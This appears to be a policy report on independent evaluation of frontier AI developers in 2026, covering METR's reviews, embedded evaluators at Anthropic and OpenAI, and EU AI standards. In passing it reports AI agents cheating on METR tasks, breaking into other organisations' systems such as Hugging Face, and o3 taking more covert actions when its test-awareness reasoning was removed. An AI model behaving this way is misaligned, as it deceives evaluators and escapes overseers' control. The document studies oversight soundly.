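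A developer could act on the measure by, for example, promising to tighten security once a model's horizon passed 40 hours. No developer appears to have published a rule like that, and there are decent reasons to hesitate. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, some of the model's successful attempts involved cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Under a 40-hour rule, the scoring method would have determined whether the model exceeded the limit.

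The higher figure is also outside the range in which METR trusts its own test. A test with few very long tasks gives little information about a model that completes nearly all of them, and long tasks are expensive to make because someone has to spend days doing each one to time it. Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was less sure of its August rating for automated research partly because its models had become too capable for its best task-based evaluations.

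For the November study, METR also relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on this version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The index also began outside the company, but only Anthropic could supply the scores for its unreleased models.

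### Access on the developer's terms

An evaluator usually has to take some of the developer's information on trust. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave the company a list of questions about the model and its training. The answers to this "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The added confidence is reasonable, but it depends on how reliable the answers were. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year, it did not assess the risk that a model might sabotage the company's own work, explaining that a convincing assessment might need much deeper engagement with the developer.

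Developers mostly choose who examines their models and which parts of their safety arguments get reviewed. METR lists three evaluations that it did with no company involvement, all of models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights. METR can't do the same with a model that exists only on a developer's servers, at least not before release. Anthropic does have a body that could order a review without management's approval. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Thezvi, 2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can also appoint directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

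Reviews can also come too late to affect the models they cover. METR's November verdict covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more, one in August or September and the other in September or October. METR's wider study included the newer models, but a formal finding that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold is of limited use if it arrives almost four months afterwards. Evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to shorten the delay.

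Redactions were a bigger problem in November than in any earlier review. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

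McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The second reason is serious, but it would justify hiding almost anything about how a company makes progress, and it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and without that right nobody outside would have known how much was missing.

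Security gives developers another reason to limit access, since every outsider with sensitive information is one more target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that it had had two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

METR's strongest safeguard for its independence is that it refuses payment for assessing risks, unlike the groups that Google DeepMind paid to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. It can afford to refuse because it has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. It does accept free model access from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is a substantial benefit because heavy use of a frontier model is expensive. METR could use donors' money to pay for access to models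 already on sale, but not to unreleased ones.

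## How did embedded evaluators go from proposal to contract?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a period, with access to some of its internal systems, records or staff. By late November 2026, METR had such an arrangement at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Researchers had suggested the idea by 2024 and worked out much of the detail by mid-2026. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised employee-level access until September 2026, after AI agents from both companies had got into other organisations' systems without permission.

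### The idea before September 2026

In an online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no outside organisation that could audit his company. Someone from METR replied that METR was short of staff, but developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger problem. The commenter listed several things METR could do without running a full evaluation, including embedding an employee at a company to observe how it worked.

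Around the same time, a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, became a contractor at Anthropic to use its models as an employee would. He was running an experiment rather than checking on the company, but he thought researchers who worked this way on safety cases might become evaluators. Others doubted that these researchers could stay independent while hoping for further access, and he agreed that this was a problem for any researcher who depends on a developer's goodwill.

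In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a much fuller design. Auditors would check companies' safety claims against non-public evidence, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They would also examine the whole company, because a model can do harm internally before its release. Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits, in the month the paper came out (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

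The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit warrants. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring system checks everything its AI agents do. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more internal material and takes less on trust, so she might compare the monitor's logs with what the agents did and ask engineers whether anyone can switch the monitor off. At level 4, she could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

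The paper has 48 authors, including three from METR, two from Apollo Research and one from Transluce. All three organisations signed agreements with OpenAI ten months later. The authors did not have to endorse every claim, but the organisations clearly knew the design before they negotiated.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a technical reason for deeper access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with AVERI in May 2026. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages from the model o3's written reasoning in which it speculated about being in a test, and o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Someone with ordinary access to a model can't edit its reasoning like this, so they may see only its better behaviour.

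Apollo and AVERI therefore asked that outside testers get the equivalent of any access a company's own testers use, unless the company can show that the outside testers don't need it. Apollo has an interest in this rule because it evaluates models for developers, but its experiment supports the request, at least for tests of deception.

Developers had also begun short trials. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents. METR and Redwood then each sent a researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued never left the premises. The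 company received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

On 28 July, during that trial, METR published a note on how outsiders could investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour. The note set out the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. METR soon had experience of such an investigation, because OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in that summer.

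### Two pledges and a paid partner

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He also pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would also embed independent evaluators, with "employee-like access".

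Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. As described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about their development and release, and speak directly to employees. They would also verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which a test of a finished model can't do.

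Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in a public letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings.

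Accenture will probably struggle to meet the second condition. It makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, including Anthropic's, so it could lose consulting work if it wrote an alarming report on Claude. Tech Policy Press notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still benefit if more companies bought AI.

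In its defence, Anthropic says that the work is urgent, that nobody has settled how to fund it, and that Accenture knows how large organisations use AI. The company also says it will work with several evaluators under different funding arrangements. METR, for example, uses its own money.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it refuses company money, but the personal ties remain, and the letter's minimum conditions don't cover them. Brundage and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy, a mandatory waiting period for people moving between a developer and an auditor in either direction.

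Even evaluators without conflicts of interest need funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Donations can support a few teams, but probably can't fund resident evaluators at every large developer for years.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

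While OpenAI was negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety leadership, urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and saying that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

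Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took OpenAI to be suggesting that he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denied ever sharing any.

OpenAI's research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found that all three fired safety researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter covered. In the statement, printed by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said the company was finalising contracts with outside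 assessors. OpenAI gave no more specific reasons, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public evidence doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee could break a rule about sensitive information while doing a job that required him to talk to METR. OpenAI could clear up part of the dispute by saying what kind of information it meant, but it says it generally keeps employment matters private.

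Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, and that staff would stop talking. OpenAI signed with METR the following month, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. The second fear is harder to check from outside. An embedded evaluator depends on employees mentioning problems over lunch, and after the dismissals an OpenAI employee might well ask a manager first.

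### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Reuters reported in the second week of October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish their findings promptly, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

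The proposal was published one day before the agreement, too late to have prompted it. But METR had probably been asking for much the same thing in private, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

The agreement gives the six METR employees at Anthropic roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. The last exclusion could limit some technical work, such as the tests Apollo wants for hidden awareness. Those tests use a model's internal activity, which may reveal something about how the company built it.

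The six evaluators work under enforceable agreements and must not share what they learn with the rest of METR. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means few people at METR can check the team's reasoning.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two organisations defined in advance, so it can't add categories after reading a draft. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR (2026) had already assessed Anthropic's redactions in its March review of a risk report, so the agreement formalised an existing practice.

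These rights still leave readers with limited evidence, as the heavy redactions in METR's November study showed.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.
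- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. They must accept redactions, but can challenge them in public.
- Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is so far the only one.

The tiers let Anthropic try out an evaluator before trusting it with more. They also give a first-tier evaluator a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides who moves up.

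Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank examiner has government authority, and the bank can't choose a different one. Anthropic chose METR, and no law appears to require it to renew the agreement.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. It described them as the first phase of a longer programme and said that it had written the procedures with input from the assessors. The four organisations have quite different jobs:

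- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can choose its priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed provisionally on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but were still discussing its scope.
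- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Both hope to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

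Goodfire's task is closer to technical help than to oversight. The blogger thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but the other three would be better choices to check OpenAI's safety claims.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's team can use code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions the two organisations have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

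The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week in August. Apollo would look for the gap in the monitor's logs and could report it if the logs were within its agreed access. If they weren't, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it couldn't tell the public about the monitor. Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before discussing the matter with an engineer who wasn't on the approved list.

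OpenAI has a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because employees can be mistaken and a rumour in an official report could do real damage. The rule about unapproved staff is harder to defend, since it discourages the people who have something awkward to report.

### What evaluators asked for and what they got

The first column combines requests from Brundage and colleagues, METR, the September letter and outside critics, so no single organisation asked for everything in it. The Anthropic column refers to METR unless it names someone else.

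| Term | What evaluators and other researchers asked for | What Anthropic granted | What OpenAI granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews | Private interviews | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Apollo may talk to approved staff, and to others only after involving OpenAI |
| Internal messages | Access to Slack, the workplace messaging tool | Internal systems on a par with those of its risk teams | No Slack for any of the four |
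| Choice of questions | Freedom to choose methods and adjust the scope; in METR's case, a broad survey of misalignment | METR may report on risks, incidents and company practices | Scope agreed in advance; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Publication | Timely publication | No veto over METR; SecureBio needs approval | Independent conclusions, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
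| Redaction | Openness about what the company has removed | Narrow, predefined categories, which METR may criticise | Confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Duration | Continuing checks as systems change | Under way since October 2026 | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, with more planned |
| Funding | No other significant business and no pay that depends on findings | METR uses its own money; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no money from developers; OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power |
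| Checks on the company's own commitments | Comparison of its practices with its stated policies | A stated purpose of embedding, and METR may publish on practices | Not part of the first four assessments |

The last row is the most important for safety frameworks, since outsiders can seldom tell whether a company follows its own framework. METR's team at Anthropic can find out. OpenAI's assessors could find dangerous behaviour that the company had missed and still learn little about whether it follows its own rules. Transluce would learn more about this from its planned second assessment, which covers how test results inform releases.

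### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Korbak wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access was "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni and Wang also saw the November terms as a retreat. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and that he asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already made the commitment.

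Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. She asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

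OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

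OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, which Anthropic had also pointed out in September. But Altman chose the comparison with employees, and an employee can ordinarily message a colleague without asking the company first. Anthropic's agreement also shows that a developer can offer considerably more. The criticism therefore seems correct about the promise, though the four assessments look worthwhile. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the terms, called the assessments reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

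Neither company appears to have changed its terms by the end of November. Apollo's four months run into 2027, so outsiders probably won't see until then how OpenAI uses its power to redact.

### Why the contracts came in the autumn of 2026

Research gave the companies a design to work from. The closest match is between *Frontier AI Auditing* and Anthropic's agreement with METR. In that paper, Brundage and colleagues suggested that part of an auditing team could work on site and see sensitive information under a restrictive confidentiality agreement, then publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Anthropic now does this with six people from METR. The match is only moderate evidence of influence, because bank examiners have long worked in a similar way and Anthropic cites them as its model.

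METR's part is easier to trace. It suggested an embedded employee in 2024, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tried short stays at both companies and then negotiated terms with them. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's assessment is narrower in scope than METR had proposed. The footnote is unusually good evidence of influence because it shows that OpenAI had the proposal and adopted part of it.

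The research doesn't explain the timing, because the auditing paper had been public for eight months before Amodei made his pledge. In those months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, and a researcher left Anthropic with dire warnings about the technology. After the pledges, both companies signed the White House accord, which included a promise to work with independent evaluators.

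ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes further and says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act. But the sentence it quotes says only that the assessments "also support" commitments under the accord. ITPro also mentions that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. The lawsuit may have made OpenAI keener to announce the contracts, but it can't explain the decision to bring in assessors, because OpenAI had been finalising the contracts since at least early October.

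The trials suggest that some form of embedding would have happened even without the summer's incidents. METR's three weeks at Anthropic came before them. The OpenAI trial began in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI may well have planned it before the break-in, since a visit that needs special devices and access to internal code probably takes weeks to arrange. Without the incidents, though, the companies might have continued with short visits and limited publication for another year or two.

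Without the research, developers would still have been under pressure to admit outside evaluators, but they might have relied more on consulting firms that they paid and whose terms they set. METR's staff could ask for specific rights because they had spent years working out what they needed to see and be free to say. They could also afford to refuse Anthropic's money.

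## How do researchers shape technical standards and the EU code of practice?

Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like, but a technical standard or an official code usually lasts for years, and no company can change it alone. Governance researchers therefore have good reason to help draft them. In Europe, some sit on the committee that writes AI standards, and others chaired the groups that wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the United States, they can send comments to NIST. The EU code's chairs had more control over the wording than researchers who worked on standards or commented to NIST.

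### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the committee's harmonised standards for the AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. The standards therefore affect a frontier developer mainly when it sells a system for a high-risk use, and perhaps indirectly when a customer builds such a system on its model.

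EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to complete the procedure. It sets out how companies that provide AI systems should organise their work to comply with the Act.

| Stage | EN 18286 | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023 and revised its request in 2025 | Very little, except through groups the Commission consults |
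| Working-group draft | Experts argued for over a year about whether to start from an international standard | Propose text, edit the draft or lead the project |
| National comments | National bodies could ask for changes | Persuade a national committee to send a comment |
| Public enquiry | Closed on 22 January 2026 | Comment through the national body, even without joining it |
| Vote | Closed on 11 June 2026, with adoption on 12 July | Nothing directly, because only national bodies vote |
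| Citation | Took effect on 14 October 2026 | Show the Commission where the text falls short of the law |

Researchers have the most room to change the text in the working group. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in this work, explained why in *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. He said drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so whoever already has a policy can set the terms of the discussion. That is usually a company offering its internal rules, but a researcher with a finished proposal could do the same.

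American technology companies wanted the quality-management group to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Other experts objected that it dealt with organisations and their processes, while the Act regulates products. The group eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The European Commission supported the objectors, telling the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act.

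A researcher without a seat in the working group can work through a national "mirror committee", which decides its country's position. Far fewer people are active in these committees than belong to them on paper. An officer from one told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write anything. One active researcher could therefore have considerable influence.

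The public enquiry is open to more people. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body. Researchers may need to comment before the official deadline because some countries close their consultations early.

The Commission doesn't draft or vote, but it can refuse to cite the finished standard. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts then in progress and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. In early 2026, seven officials were following JTC 21 as observers. A researcher who convinced those officials that a clause fell short of the Act would have a powerful ally, since the committee has little use for a standard that the Commission won't cite.

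Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard became applicable after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that it was the first harmonised standard for the Act. Providers of high-risk systems who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management.

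### The shortcuts of October 2025

The AI standards were badly late by the autumn of 2025. At their 14–16 October meeting, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, JTC 21 was to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the committee could skip the formal vote and publish.

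Suppose the researcher from the retesting example wants one of these six drafts to require new tests whenever a provider connects its system to new tools. She isn't in the small group, so she sends her comment during the enquiry. Normally the committee would deal with it before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, the committee can publish the draft and leave her comment for the next edition, so her best chance of getting the requirement into this one is to know someone in the small group.

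Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that the measures were temporary. The standards organisations did have a real problem with delays, which Commission officials told JTC 21 in November came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. A small group may finish a draft faster, but it also gives even more influence to the few people who had time to be active before October.

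EN 18286 appears to have gone through a formal approval vote. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the vote as closing on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to a month later.

At the end of 2026, EN 18286 still appeared to be the only standard the Commission had cited for the Act. According to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's government quality site, Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. But the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, and following these gives companies no presumption of complying with the law. The standard on risk management is still under development.

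The EU postponed parts of the law, and the amending regulation gives the late standards as one of its reasons. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys begin on 2 August 2028. A standards committee can therefore affect companies as much by failing to agree on a text as by weakening it.

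### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others described as members, and a few it found through sources such as conference profiles. It identified 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
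| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from IBM, Microsoft and Huawei, while most European companies had just one representative. It could not confirm every membership and relied largely on what people wrote about themselves. Consultants may advertise committee work more eagerly than civil servants do, so the method may overstate consultants' share.

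The European Commission at first acknowledged that industry experts were in the majority. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the total number of experts above 200 and called the industry majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that many more civil society experts were taking part than in other work on product safety.

A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a March 2025 questionnaire. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check them.

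The difference between the two counts may be due largely to how the questionnaire classified consultants. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, academia, civil society and all the "others" total 65 people, or 45%. Counting the 24 consultants as independents raises the total to 89 people, or 62%, so their classification could decide whether industry appears to have a majority on the committee. The membership may also have changed between the two counts, or company employees may have been less likely to answer the questionnaire.

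Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of power, because some members attend every meeting and others hardly take part. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that he had seen people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until he realised that they all had the same line manager. A multinational can arrange this by joining the national body in each country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations. A delegation head has to present the position her national committee agreed on, but can do so with more or less conviction.

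### What keeps researchers out?

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, who described obstacles familiar to university researchers. One person from a nonprofit needed nine months to get access to documents. Companies had experts who had worked on standards for twenty years and knew the rules by heart. Participants generally paid for their own travel, and some also had to follow the international committee, ISO/IEC's SC 42, where a related text might already be under discussion.

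These interviews come from a group that campaigns against corporate influence, and several interviewees were anonymous. But the main complaint has support from the committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, who said on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than nonprofits, even when the nonprofits mobilise everything they can. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standards system also found that long procedures, costs and a lack of skills made it harder for groups that represent society to contribute.

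The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Their grants range from about €366,000 a year for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses, and have to cover standards in every field, from toys to AI. The organisations can't vote on the drafts, but Small Business Standards runs the working group on quality and risk management, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. Experts from the consumer organisation ANEC were also involved in EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

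None of these four represents AI safety researchers, so researchers have to find a place in a national delegation. Universities may not reward them for standards work, because a clause in a standard has no named author and nobody can cite it as the researcher's work.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the committee's secrecy to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. She also asked for the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members.

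The Commission replied that it had no list of affiliations. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The Commission also argued that a draft is not part of EU law until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the public has no overriding right to the minutes or the experts' contributions. It opposed applying to the committee the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

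That is a reasonable argument against banning company experts, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know who they work for. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that important questions about transparency remained, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. On 27 November she asked it to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By then the committee had already finished its first standard in private, and the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply.

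### SaferAI and the risk-management standard

James Gealy's work is probably the best test of what a governance researcher can achieve in this system. He leads standards work at SaferAI, the French nonprofit that also graded companies' safety frameworks. According to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*, he co-leads the European project on AI risk management and edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an international specification on benchmarking and red-teaming advanced language models. He previously spent fifteen years in the space industry, where he worked on testing and launching supply craft for the International Space Station, according to his OECD profile, *James Gealy*.

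JTC 21 sent its risk-management draft, prEN 18228, to public enquiry in May 2026. A standards seller offers a free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) with the table of contents, introduction and scope, but readers have to pay for the full text.

Like SaferAI's published framework, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. It has separate sections on how to set these criteria for individual risks and for all remaining risks together, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

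But ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, explains the European draft's structure much better. Both documents have sections on the competence of personnel, the risk management file, the completeness of risk control and the evaluation of overall residual risk, under almost the same names and in nearly the same order. According to its introduction, the draft also builds on established principles of risk management for product safety. The committee appears to have started from the medical device standard and adapted it to AI.

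Much of what the committee added comes from the AI Act, which requires providers to test their systems, consider foreseeable misuse, protect fundamental rights, and reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable. A draft that left these out would never get a citation. Apart from what came from ISO 14971 and the Act, the clearest similarity to SaferAI's framework is how much attention the draft gives to acceptance criteria. That is weak evidence of influence, since anyone who had worked on medical devices might have wanted the same emphasis.

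In the draft, industry lost most clearly on the definition of risk. ISO's AI standards had defined risk broadly enough to include risks to a company's own goals. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The European draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and states that the standard is not for managing risks that organisations face. Gealy may well have argued for this change, but the Commission had also rejected the broader definition, so the committee would probably have had to drop it even without him.

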